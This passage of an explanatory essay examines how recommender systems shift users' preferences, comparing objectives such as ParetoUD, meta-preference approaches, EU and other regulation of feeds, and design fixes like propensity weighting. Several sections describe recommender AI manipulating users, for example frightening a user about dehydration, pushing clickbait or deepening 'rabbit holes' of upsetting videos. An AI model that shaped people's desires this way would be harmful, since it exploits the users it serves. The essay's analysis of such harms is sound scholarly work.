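| Initial reward | The person at the start | The system may lock people in or make them miserable |
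| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the system | The system can't help people improve on that development, and may still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided the system leaves the development of their preferences unchanged | The system often does nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | The system may choose clickbait |
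| Privileged reward | One version that the designer considers correct | The designer has to know which version that is |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each with a veto | The system often does nothing |

A system that serves a person's initial self may still change that person. Carroll and colleagues show this with Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. Maximising the initial Derek's scores means pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, although he then hates it and scores every step at −10. The natural shifts objective gives the same result, because without the system Derek would have gone on dreaming of poetry.

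Myopic systems, which look only one step ahead, can also do damage. In another example, such a system recommends clickbait because it pleases the user more than ordinary news at first, but the clickbait leaves the user disillusioned with everything the system recommends afterwards.

ParetoUD, which stands for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, is the team's own cautious proposal. A policy π (a rule for choosing actions) is acceptable only if, for every cognitive state θ the person could reach,

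expected total of R_θ under π ≥ expected total of R_θ if the system does nothing

The system then picks an acceptable policy that can't be made better for one version of the person without being made worse for another. Bob as he is now can therefore veto a policy that would convert him.

The trouble is that other people would have the same veto. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise, which would energise her. When tired, she doesn't want nudges, but once energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give this case exactly the same numbers as Bob's. ParetoUD protects Bob and leaves Diana on the couch. No formula that depends only on the numbers could protect Bob and also get Diana moving, because the two cases differ only in what the numbers describe. (Diana may of course be right that she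 should be left alone.)

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. That is true in Bob's and Diana's cases, but the criterion can also be too permissive. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. The system can frighten him about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD recommends frightening him, even though he then scores his days at −5 instead of −1. The vetoes don't prevent this, because no version of Charlie compares being calm with being afraid. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly express preferences about changing from one state of mind to another.

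The model also assumes that the system has the option of doing nothing, but a feed has to show something. In the clickbait example, the team counts showing ordinary news as doing nothing and admits that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. For Ana's app, doing nothing might mean a chronological feed, a random one or no app at all, and the vetoes would have different effects in each case.

### Asking people how they want to change

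A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, likes a film but wishes they didn't. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that only meta-preferences can distinguish welcome changes in preference from unwelcome ones. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so a recommender that got him to like them would be helping him.

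People also have preferences about how their preferences change. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls these preference-change preferences, and distinguishes permissible changes from manipulation. Marek might be happy to acquire a taste for jazz by listening to it, but not by watching an advertisement that makes people who dislike jazz look stupid.

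Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender ask for consent before showing something that would change a user, much as film ratings warn people before they watch. It could also show users what it has inferred about them, so that someone listed as loving 1970s musicals could say that this was a passing whim. Asking for consent to a general direction is more realistic than asking about every clip, because nobody can predict what one clip will do to one person. If the app had asked Owen in his first week whether he wanted help to meet people or help to enjoy being alone, he would have answered without hesitation.

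The weakness, which Ashton and Franklin acknowledge, is that a recommender could also change meta-preferences. After a year of videos praising solitude, Owen may both enjoy being alone and be proud of it. Asking what he thinks of that pride doesn't solve the problem, because the recommender could have changed that opinion too. Ashton and Franklin say that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, as when a nearby burger restaurant changes what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy. They leave open how easily a recommender could change meta-preferences.

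Kanwal and Tran use meta-preferences as limits on what a system may do while it tries to make someone's life go well. One limit concerns conflict among a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values. Another requires that the person endorse the whole course of events when looking back from the end. Owen's feed could satisfy both. He used to want company he didn't have, but now his wants match his life, and he approves of how he got there. Kanwal and Tran also want to protect people from manipulation, but applying that limit to Owen would again require a way to recognise manipulation.

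An app could record what Owen says he wants at the start and ask him again later. If his answers changed, the company would have a reason to look at what it had been showing him, though the change wouldn't prove that the app had manipulated him. His early answers needn't bind him for ever, so this avoids the worst problem with letting his earlier self decide.

### The paternalism objection

Suppose a regulator ordered Owen's app to show fewer videos about solitude. Owen could reasonably object that he is an adult, that he likes the videos and that he never asked for the regulator's view of a good life. Ana would have an even stronger objection, because a government that could restrict feeds for making people angry about rents could use the same power against its critics.

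Pettigrew distinguishes two kinds of paternalist. A means paternalist helps people achieve what they already want, while an ends paternalist tries to give them better aims. Helping Ana stop scrolling at midnight, if she wants to sleep, is means paternalism, the milder kind. Deciding that Owen ought to want friends is ends paternalism.

Feeds unavoidably influence people, but that doesn't justify influencing them on purpose. Defenders of intervention often argue that since every feed has some order and every order influences people, a platform might as well choose a beneficial one. This is a weak argument. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, passengers on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

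A better reply is that a rule can restrict the company without restricting the user. Owen could still search for videos about solitude or ask for a feed full of them. The rule would only stop the app from making him want to see people less so that he stays home and watches more. One can object to a company changing Owen's desires for its own benefit without having a view about which desires he should have.

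This reply still leaves some paternalism, because some users would get a feed they liked less unless they changed a setting, and somebody has to choose the default. But it is a much better argument for rules about what a company may reward its software for, and what users can refuse, than for rules about which videos or opinions people may see.

### What a designer or regulator can decide anyway

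The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several philosophers who think practical decisions needn't wait for an agreed definition of manipulation. Anne Barnhill recommends identifying the feature of an influence that bothers people and asking whether that feature is a problem. Cass Sunstein argues that an approximate definition is enough for a legal right against the forms of manipulation that governments should regulate.

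A designer could start by ruling out influence that every version of the person rejects. This reverses ParetoUD, which permits only what every version accepts. Lena didn't want the disease clips before she saw them, she doesn't want them now, and she presumably wouldn't want them if she had never used the app. Her app can therefore give a few taps on "not interested" more weight than all the clips she finishes, without anyone having to decide which Lena is the real one. Marek's app can keep recommending jazz, since no version of him seriously objects.

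Where the versions disagree, as in Owen's and Ana's cases, a designer can still decide how the app may influence users. According to *Responsible Personalisation*, influence can be acceptable if it helps users pursue their own goals, if it happens openly, and if they know enough to refuse it and are able to. An app could meet these conditions fairly well by asking users about their goals early on, explaining plainly what it is designed to increase, and letting them refuse or reverse a change without losing the rest of the service.

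A regulator can decide who is responsible for harm that a company should have foreseen, even if nobody intended it. It can also require more caution where people find it hard to refuse or mistakes do serious harm. A fifteen-year-old has had less time than an adult to work out what she wants, and a lonely man may have nobody to tell him that he has changed. A mistake about Owen could deprive him of years of friendship, which is much worse than the few dull evenings Marek would have after a mistake about his taste in music.

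## How fast the loop runs and how fast regulators act

Premise 3 of the argument for acting early is that recommenders change people faster than regulators can detect the change, decide what to do and enforce the decision. Suppose a regulator decides tomorrow that Lena's app must give more weight to her taps on "not interested" than to the disease clips she finishes. Lena is fifteen, and if the company fights the decision, she could be an adult before her feed has to change.

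### From a tap to a new model

A feed can adapt to someone within a session, before any retraining, as TikTok's did with Kaplan and colleagues' bots.

Retraining can also be very fast. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system built by ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. In ordinary batch training, engineers collect data, train the model on it and then replace the old version. Monolith uses online training, in which the model keeps learning from responses as they arrive. When Ana finishes a clip, software creates a training example by combining her action with a record of what the system knew about her and the clip when it made the recommendation. Training servers then adjust the lists of numbers that represent Ana and the clip. About once a minute, they copy the changed lists to the servers that choose what people see. The rest of the network changes more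 slowly, so the engineers copy it only about once a day.

ByteDance wanted this speed because users' interests drift. When its engineers cut the interval between copies from five hours to one hour and then to 30 minutes, predictions on a set of advertising data became more accurate each time. In a week-long live test on an advertising model, online training scored 14 to 18% higher than batch training every day on a standard measure of how well a model ranks clicked items above ignored ones.

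Other companies retrain less often. Disney+, for example, updates its homepage model several times a week. But a model that takes a long viewing history as input can follow Ana's interests closely between updates, so retraining frequency is a poor guide to how fast a feed adapts to one person. It has more effect on how soon her behaviour changes other people's feeds.

The table compares these times with the stages of policy. For the two changes in attitudes, it gives the length of the experiment, so the changes may have happened sooner.

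| Stage | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Feed adapts | X takes account of a user's latest action | Next request |
| Feed narrows | TikTok concentrates on a bot's topic | Within 200 videos |
| Model updates | Monolith copies changed lists to live servers | About 1 minute |
| Model updates | Disney+ retrains its homepage model | Several times a week |
| Attitudes change | Feelings about the opposing party, on X | 1 week |
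| Attitudes change | Views on policy, on X | 7 weeks |
| Detection | Press report on TikTok's feed to EU proceedings | 2 years 7 months |
| Investigation | EU proceedings to preliminary finding on TikTok's "rabbit holes" | Almost 2 years 9 months |
| Decision | Preliminary findings to fine, in the EU's case against X | Almost 17 months |
| Legislation | EU Digital Services Act, proposal to entry into force | 23 months |
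| Application | The same act, entry into force to first duties for the largest platforms | 9 months |

### The case against TikTok

In July 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on automated TikTok accounts that it had assigned secret interests. One account lingered on sad videos, and after about 36 minutes of viewing, 93% of the videos TikTok showed it were about sadness or depression.

The EU had no suitable law in force at the time. The Digital Services Act (DSA), its main law on online platforms, began to apply to the largest ones in August 2023. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the act against those platforms, and it opened proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the issues under investigation include addictive design, the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommender systems, and the risk that minors who misstate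 their age see unsuitable material.

Almost two years later, on 6 February 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings on TikTok's addictive design. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender among the features whose risks TikTok had not adequately assessed. The Commission also thought users could dismiss TikTok's screen-time tools too easily. Slaughter and May reports that the Commission expected TikTok to change the basic design of its service, perhaps by limiting addictive features, enforcing breaks at night and adapting the recommender. A TikTok spokesperson told Gizmodo that this depiction of the platform was "categorically false and entirely meritless".

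On 24 July 2026, the European Commission issued further preliminary findings about minors' accounts on TikTok. According to the IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, minors could make their accounts public, and TikTok could then recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any of its users.

The European Commission published its preliminary findings on rabbit holes on 6 November 2026. Its press release, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. When someone repeatedly watches upsetting videos, the system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest", according to the press release as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok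 For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). The findings cover both TikTok's assessment of this risk and its measures to reduce it. TikTok called them "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026).

As of early December 2026, all of these findings are still preliminary, and TikTok is under no order to change its feed. According to IT-Online, TikTok can examine the Commission's files and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators. The Commission may then rule that TikTok has broken the law and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

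The timing of these decisions is hard to predict. The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X, in December 2025, almost 17 months after its preliminary findings. That case was about verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, so it may be a poor guide. At the same pace, a decision on TikTok's addictive design would come in July 2027 and one on rabbit holes around the end of March 2028. TikTok could end the matter sooner by offering changes that the Commission then makes binding.

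The findings are about what TikTok shows people and how this may harm their mental health. The Commission doesn't have to prove that anyone's preferences have changed, and the case provides no evidence for Premise 1.

### More than a million updates

The finding on rabbit holes came 991 days after proceedings opened. If TikTok's feed ran on a system like Monolith throughout that time and copied changed lists to its live servers once a minute, it made about 1.4 million updates. At one update a day the total would be 991, and at three a week, which is closer to Disney+'s schedule, about 425.

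Most of the updates counted in the largest of these numbers would have made very little difference. ByteDance's engineers back up Monolith's training servers only once a day, so a server that fails can lose up to a day's learning. In their example with 15 million daily users, failures would erase a day's feedback from about 15,000 of them once every ten days, a loss the engineers considered tolerable.

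In the illustrative model of Ana's preferences, her interest depends on how strongly the feed exaggerates it (k), how impressionable she is (a) and how often she opens the app, but not on how many times the platform retrains its recommender. Suppose that k is 2, that she opens the app once a day and that she starts with a deviation of 0.01 from indifference. If a is 0.001, her deviation after 991 days is only about 0.027. If a is 0.1, the topic fills almost her whole feed within two months. The platform could make 1.4 million updates in either case.

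### What has to be faster than what

Premise 3 is clearly true of exposure, because a feed can narrow in an afternoon, faster than any court or agency could respond. But exposure can also be reversed quickly, as happened when Kaplan and colleagues' bots used "not interested". So a regulator who acts three years late can still order a change that takes effect within days.

The best evidence of how quickly a feed can change preferences is the seven-week experiment in which X's algorithm shifted some users' political views. The Commission's proceedings against TikTok had lasted about twenty times as long when it reached its finding on rabbit holes. If a popular platform introduced a feed with a similar effect tomorrow, the feed would almost certainly change some users' views before regulators imposed any penalty.

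How much this matters depends on whether the shift compounds (Premise 2). If the shift happens once and then stops, a regulator who acts in the third year faces a shift of the same size as one who acts in the third month. Delay can still do harm, since people may have voted or quarrelled with relatives in the meantime. If the shift compounds, each month of delay makes it larger and perhaps harder to undo. The experiments so far give weak evidence that the shift levels off, which makes regulatory lag less dangerous than the comparison of speeds alone suggests.

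A law can also regulate a process without tracking every change it produces. A health inspector can check that a kitchen has a working fridge and that the cook washes his hands without tasting every sandwich, and the same rules apply when the menu changes. Similarly, a rule that a teenager's stated wishes must count for more than her viewing time applies to a recommender model however often it retrains.

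Companies may also change their recommendations before any law requires it, as YouTube did in 2019. Investigating one company may affect others too. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) extends its legal analysis of the November findings to other very large platforms with similar feeds, which have the same duties. A rival of TikTok that expects to be investigated next has a reason to look at its own recommendations now.

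Voluntary changes are an unreliable way to slow the loop, though. The company chooses them, outsiders can seldom verify them, and the company can reverse them once the public stops paying attention. Meta's emergency changes to Facebook around the 2020 US election, for example, were temporary.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads.

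In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain. This version of the app gave users points for tasks such as watching videos, and they could exchange the points for rewards. The European Commission opened proceedings on 22 April because TikTok had not assessed the risks before the launch, and it threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later. It then promised to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently, and the Commission made that promise binding on 5 August, 105 days after the proceedings began.

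The Commission's case against the For You feed has taken far longer, because the feed is the core of TikTok's business and showing that its safeguards are inadequate requires much more evidence. The TikTok Lite rewards were a new feature in two countries, so TikTok could drop them with little loss, and the missing assessment was easy to prove. Even then, the Commission could move quickly only because the DSA already existed and didn't require it to show that the rewards had made anyone addicted.

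Recommenders fit the dilemma only partly, because the software stays easy to change long after it becomes popular. A company can alter a ranking weight in an afternoon. Its revenue, the livelihoods of creators who have learned what the feed promotes, and users themselves are harder to change. Turning off X's algorithm didn't move users' views back, possibly because they still followed accounts they had found through it.

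Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer decisions that are easy to correct and to keep looking for evidence that they were mistaken. This supports a moderate version of the argument for acting early, in which a government that is uncertain about harm adopts rules it can later relax instead of waiting for certainty.

### Duties that apply before harm is proved

The DSA is designed for this sort of uncertainty. Article 34 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess systemic risks from their services, including effects on minors, elections, and people's physical and mental well-being. They must do this at least once a year, and before they introduce any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The article covers foreseeable effects as well as actual ones, so platforms can't wait for conclusive studies before assessing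 them. They must also consider how the design of their recommender systems influences the risks.

Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks. Testing and adapting a recommender is one of the listed options. Isola argues that the effectiveness of measures against rabbit holes depends on whether users receive fewer and shorter runs of videos that are harmful because of repetition.

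Neither article mentions changes in users' preferences. A recommender that shifted political views might create a risk to elections or public debate, and one that made users miserable would affect their well-being. Owen, who now turns down invitations and is content, is harder to fit into either category. Marek's new love of jazz raises no concern under the act, which seems right.

These broad duties don't become outdated when a company replaces its model, but they are slow to enforce. TikTok and the Commission can spend years disagreeing about whether an assessment was adequate. A precise rule leaves less to argue about, although it is easier to design around.

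Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling for each of their recommender systems. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as interests or behaviour. The requirement applies regardless of whether anyone has shown that profiling is harmful or how often the model retrains.

Its weakness is that users have to find and choose the option. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to respect the choices of Dutch users who had picked a feed without profiling, because Facebook and Instagram kept switching them back to the default. Even a choice that lasts won't remove the effects of earlier recommendations, such as the accounts someone already follows.

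Article 28 requires online platforms to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors. The Commission published non-binding guidelines on this duty in July 2025. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes them as the first regulatory framework to distinguish implicit signals, such as scrolling and clicks, from what users explicitly tell a platform. The guidelines recommend that a user's feedback have a lasting effect on the feed.

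### The proposed KIDS Act

On 17 September 2026, the Commission proposed to turn some of that advice into law. The EU KIDS Act would set a minimum age of 15 for opening an account on most social media without a parent. It would also regulate the design of services for everyone under 18.

Article 9, on addictive design, would bar social media and video platforms from any design or practice that is "intended or likely" to make minors use a service compulsively or too much (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). It lists autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that draw minors back, rewards for posting or livestreaming, and mechanisms that penalise people for staying away. Because the wording includes "likely", a regulator wouldn't need to prove that anyone at the company meant to create a compulsion.

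*EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts* (Rijo, 2026) describes what Article 10 of the Act would require of recommenders. Platforms would have to give primary weight to the preferences that minors state, turn off by default any recommendations based on implicit engagement signals, and stop using personal data from outside the service. They would also have to avoid recommending content that puts minors at risk, including content that becomes risky when seen repeatedly. When evaluating their recommenders, they would have to include measures of quality, safety and mental health.

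Of the laws and bills discussed here, this one comes closest to cutting the feedback loop. Under the default setting, Lena could finish fifty disease clips without causing the app to send her more, while her taps on "not interested" would still count. But she would also find it harder to discover things she doesn't yet know she likes. Marek, for example, would never have told an app as a teenager that he wanted jazz.

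In November 2025, the European Parliament had called for a stricter measure, a complete ban on engagement-based recommendations for minors (European Parliament, *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*). The proposed KIDS Act would disable them only by default, so a minor could apparently still turn them on. A platform would then have a strong incentive to make turning them on as tempting as possible.

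The proposal also includes a way to update part of it. The minimum age of 15 would apply to services with any of several risky features, including recommendations based on profiling and designs that encourage heavy use. According to Dreyer's *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, the Commission could extend this list by delegated act, which is a rule it adopts using a power that an existing law gives it. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block such a rule, but they don't have to negotiate a new law. If a platform invented a new way to keep children watching, the Commission could add it to the list.

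The KIDS Act can't become law until Parliament and the member states agree to it (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). The Commission is collecting public feedback.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would cover adults too. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Article 3(3) states that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision". *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, an analysis by four legal scholars (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), treats this as a clarification of existing law. The provision matters for feeds because a company can profit from another hour of a user's attention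 without selling the user anything.

Article 17 covers addictive design features that can encourage compulsive use, including autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and some interactions with AI. It largely requires companies to let users turn these features off. The Commission considered making companies turn them off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) argues that relying on an off switch leaves too much to users. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred that people opt in to such features.

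She also fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusal so tedious that people blamed the privacy rules. Her objection is serious, because someone who can't stop scrolling at midnight is in a poor position to search for a setting that would stop her. Turning off autoplay also probably wouldn't change the ranking. Ana might watch fewer clips, which would slow the loop, but the app would still learn from the ones she watched.

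The proposal relies more heavily on delegated acts than the KIDS Act does. Article 10 would ban interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers, with a blacklist of designs that are always illegal. Article 10(3) would let the Commission add to or change the list. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that only the legislature could amend the old directive's blacklist. It expects disputes over the new power's limits, because EU law reserves the essential elements of legislation for Parliament and the Council. Article 17 also contains an updating power. Sibony and colleagues welcome these powers but consider them too narrow, since the Commission could update only the digital part of the blacklist.

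Updating a list would save time only after the law exists, and this law has been slow to develop. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) cites a Parliament resolution on addictive design from 12 December 2023, almost three years before the proposal. In between, the Commission published an evaluation of existing consumer law in October 2024, and Parliament passed two more resolutions.

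Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions. The DSA came into force 23 months after the Commission proposed it. At the same pace, the Digital Fairness Act would come into force in October 2028 and, under its own timetable, apply 12 months later, nearly six years after Parliament's resolution. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog nevertheless considers 12 months a short time for a law that would require companies to redesign interfaces across the consumer internet.

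*From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) describes the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Existing law may already cover some of the same practices, and Domínguez de Olazábal worries that companies will use the new off switch as a defence against it.

### China, Britain and two American states

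| Law | Main rule for feeds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's provisions on algorithmic recommendation | No models that induce addiction or excessive spending, and an easy way to turn personalised recommendations off | Applied since March 2022 |
| UK Online Safety Act | Keep the most harmful content out of children's feeds and limit other harmful content | Child safety duties applied since July 2025 |
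| California's SB 976 | No personalised feed for a minor without a parent's consent, with some exceptions | Signed in September 2024, with a duty to establish users' ages due on 1 January 2027 |
| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | No personalised feed for a minor without a parent's consent, with some exceptions | Signed in June 2024, to take effect 180 days after the attorney general finalises the rules |

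China acted fastest. Its internet regulator published draft rules in August 2021, and the final version took effect on 1 March 2022, about six months later. Platforms must regularly review their algorithms. They must also let users choose or delete the tags the system uses to describe them, much as Ashton and Franklin proposed. The fines in the rules are small, at most 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), but Chinese authorities can put pressure on companies in many other ways.

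Regulating quickly did not settle the matter in China. The rules had applied for more than two and a half years when, in November 2024, regulators launched a campaign against "information cocoons", roughly their term for filter bubbles, and against feeds that encourage addiction. The rules also require platforms to promote "mainstream values", so they limit companies' influence over users while adding the government's. Anyone who objects to a company shaping Ana's opinions about rents should object at least as much to this requirement.

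Britain's law focuses more on content. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, but its child safety duties applied only from 25 July 2025, after the regulator, Ofcom, had written detailed codes. Services with risky recommenders must keep material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. These rules can help a child whose feed fills with such material, but they may do little for Lena, because the harm to her comes mainly from repetition, and a factual clip about a rare disease probably isn't in any of the banned categories.

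The California and New York laws regulate how platforms select posts for minors. A platform may still show minors posts from accounts they follow or videos they search for, but it needs a parent's consent to select posts using information about the minor. New York's attorney general published draft rules in September 2025 and took comments until 1 December. Even if she had finalised the rules that day, New York's law would not have taken effect until the end of May 2026, almost two years after the governor signed it.

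In the United States, the main legal objection to regulating feeds is that choosing what appears in them is speech protected by the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a platform expresses itself when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards. The Court didn't decide whether this also applies to feeds that respond only to how users behave. Companies therefore weaken their claim that a feed expresses their views when they insist that it simply gives users what they want.

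In September 2025, the federal appeals court that covers California rejected a general challenge by NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, to the state's feed rule. The judges reasoned that whether a feed is expressive can depend on how a particular company's algorithm works. But they blocked a separate rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default. Meta, Google and TikTok filed lawsuits against the California law two months later.

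Such laws also might not work. To apply them, a platform has to find out who is a minor, and checks strict enough to catch most teenagers may require adults to prove their age too. Parents can also give consent, and some will do so to end an argument.

Guess and colleagues' experiments with adults provide the closest evidence on what happens without a personalised feed. A chronological feed reduced the time people spent on the platforms but did not measurably reduce their polarisation. If teenagers respond similarly, these laws may reduce compulsive use but do little about changes that have already happened. A law that applied from a teenager's first day on a platform might do more, because the algorithm would have had no chance to influence whom she follows.

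## Design changes that slow or weaken the loop

A law that requires a platform to reduce the risks of its recommender leaves engineers to work out how. They can change the data the system learns from, how often it retrains, how it ranks items, what its training rewards, or what users can control. Some of these changes give the system more accurate information about Ana but don't slow the change in her tastes. One real attempt to reduce people's use of an app at night increased it.

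### Exploration and reweighted data

Exploration weakens the loop by diluting the personalised feed, so Ana sees fewer feud clips. But it also adds responses that the log would otherwise lack, and this extra information can strengthen the loop by helping the system match her leanings more precisely.

Jiang and colleagues found both effects in their simulation, in which clicks raise a user's interest and ignored recommendations lower it. They added random noise to the scores of a recommender that knew the user's interests perfectly. A little noise made interests run to extremes faster, because the system then recommended items that changed the user more quickly than its original top-scoring items did. Adding more noise slowed the drift again.

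A growing catalogue helped more. When the simulation started with 100 items and gained five at every step, random recommendation and two methods that learn by trial and error stopped the drift, because they kept recommending items the user had rarely or never seen. New items didn't stop the drift for the recommenders with perfect knowledge, which kept returning to the items that suited them. The simulation treats a user's interest in each item as unrelated to their interest in the others. A short-video app gains far more than five clips at a time, but a clip much like those the user has already watched, such as yet another feud video, is hardly a new item in that sense.

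Exploration shows people some things they don't want. A completely random feed would end the data loop, but people wouldn't want to use it. Inverse propensity weighting, also called inverse propensity scoring, instead corrects the data by dividing each response by the item's propensity, its chance of appearing.

Consider the batch of 100 clips in which Ana saw 96 about cooking and 4 about gardening, and finished half of each. The raw counts of 48 and 2 suggested that she had gone off gardening. If each place in the batch had a 96% chance of going to cooking and a 4% chance of going to gardening, the weighted counts are

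48 ÷ 0.96 = 50 for cooking, and 2 ÷ 0.04 = 50 for gardening

The weighting shows that she likes both equally. But if she had finished three of the four gardening clips, the gardening count would have risen to 75. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes the general problem that a few heavily weighted responses can dominate the estimate when propensities are small.

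Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, compare showing someone a film to giving a patient a drug. In both cases, the outcomes on record come from people who were likely to get the treatment. Their estimate of a recommender's average error is

(1/N) × the sum of (error ÷ P) over all observed ratings

Here N is the number of possible user-film pairs, and P is the chance of observing the rating for a given pair.

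They tested this on a partly synthetic dataset in which they knew how every user would rate every film. They revealed only about 5% of the ratings and under-represented low ones, as happens when people mostly watch films they expect to like. They then compared two sets of predictions. The first wrongly gave five stars to many films that users would rate one star, and the second wrongly gave five stars to many that users would rate four. The true average error was 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. An ordinary average over the visible ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, which made the first set look better even though it would lead to much worse recommendations. The weighted estimates averaged 0.102 and 0.026, matching the true errors.

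The researchers knew the propensities because they had chosen them. On a real platform, users also decide what to watch, so engineers have to estimate the propensities. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) warns that the method is reliable only if those estimates are right, and that checking them is still an open problem in complex cases. More recent work, such as *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026), tries to estimate how likely people would be to interact with items if every item had an equal chance of appearing.

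The method also requires every item to have some chance of appearing, and that fails if an app never shows the same clip twice. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, propose a correction that can handle this case. They point out that past ratings influence the next recommendations only through the system's current predictions of what each user likes, so adjusting for those predictions is enough to separate the effect of a recommendation from the history that led to it. To apply the correction, engineers would change only how much each example counts in training.

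Krauth and colleagues illustrate the problem with two viewers, one who likes drama and horror and another who likes drama and science fiction. If both see dramas first and rate them highly, an ordinary system keeps showing them dramas and treats their tastes as the same. In simulations, the correction gave more accurate predictions than earlier methods, and it could also keep recommendations from becoming more alike.

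All of these corrections act on the data loop. Krauth and colleagues assume that each viewer's true tastes stay fixed. If Ana has really come to love feuds, a perfectly weighted log will reflect that, and the app will show her more of them. In the illustrative model, the feed already measures her interest exactly, so propensity weighting would change nothing.

### Retraining less often

In that model, with a = 0.1 and k = 2, the feed adjusts after every session and a small leaning doubles about every 7 sessions. Suppose the app instead retrains once every 30 sessions and keeps the same mix of topics in between. Each retraining sets the feed's deviation from an even split at twice Ana's own. Her interest then closes a tenth of the remaining gap each session. By the next retraining, it has closed about 96% of the original gap, so her deviation has grown by a factor of about 1.96 and doubles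 about every 31 sessions.

The loop is slower but still unstable, because each new feed exaggerates any interest Ana already shows. Friends, work and boredom may also pull her back towards the middle, but the retraining interval doesn't change how strong that pull must be. Her leaning still dies away only if b is larger than a(k − 1).

A simulation by Chaney and colleagues gives some support for slower retraining. Users' choices kept growing more alike when the system retrained at every step, but not when it trained only once. The simulated users had fixed tastes, however, so the result is evidence only about the data loop.

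On real platforms, a feed can follow Ana's latest clicks between updates, so engineers would also have to limit how quickly new clicks affect her own feed to get the delay in the illustrative model. That would make the app worse at responding to good reasons for a change, such as Ana moving house and wanting gardening videos. ByteDance's experiments with Monolith suggest that companies would also lose predictive accuracy.

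### Limiting how far the ranking follows a leaning

A platform can also weaken the loop by reserving part of the feed for an even split between the two topics, whatever the user's interest. If the app reserves 20% of Ana's feed this way, a small leaning doubles about every 12 sessions. A small leaning stops growing only when the reserved part reaches 50%. In general, the reserved part must be at least 1 − 1/k of the feed, so a feed that exaggerates her interest more strongly needs a larger reserve.

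Another limit caps any one topic's share of the feed. The cap has no effect while Ana's leaning is small, but it restricts how far that leaning can grow. The table compares these changes, assuming that nothing else in her life affects her interest.

| Change | Time for a small leaning to double | Where a leaning towards topic A ends up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 sessions | Close to 1 |
| Retraining every 30 sessions | 31 sessions | Close to 1 |
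| 20% of the feed split evenly | 12 sessions | About 0.89 |
| Topic A capped at 70% of the feed | 7 sessions | 0.70 |
| 50% of the feed split evenly | Never | Slowly back to 0.50 |

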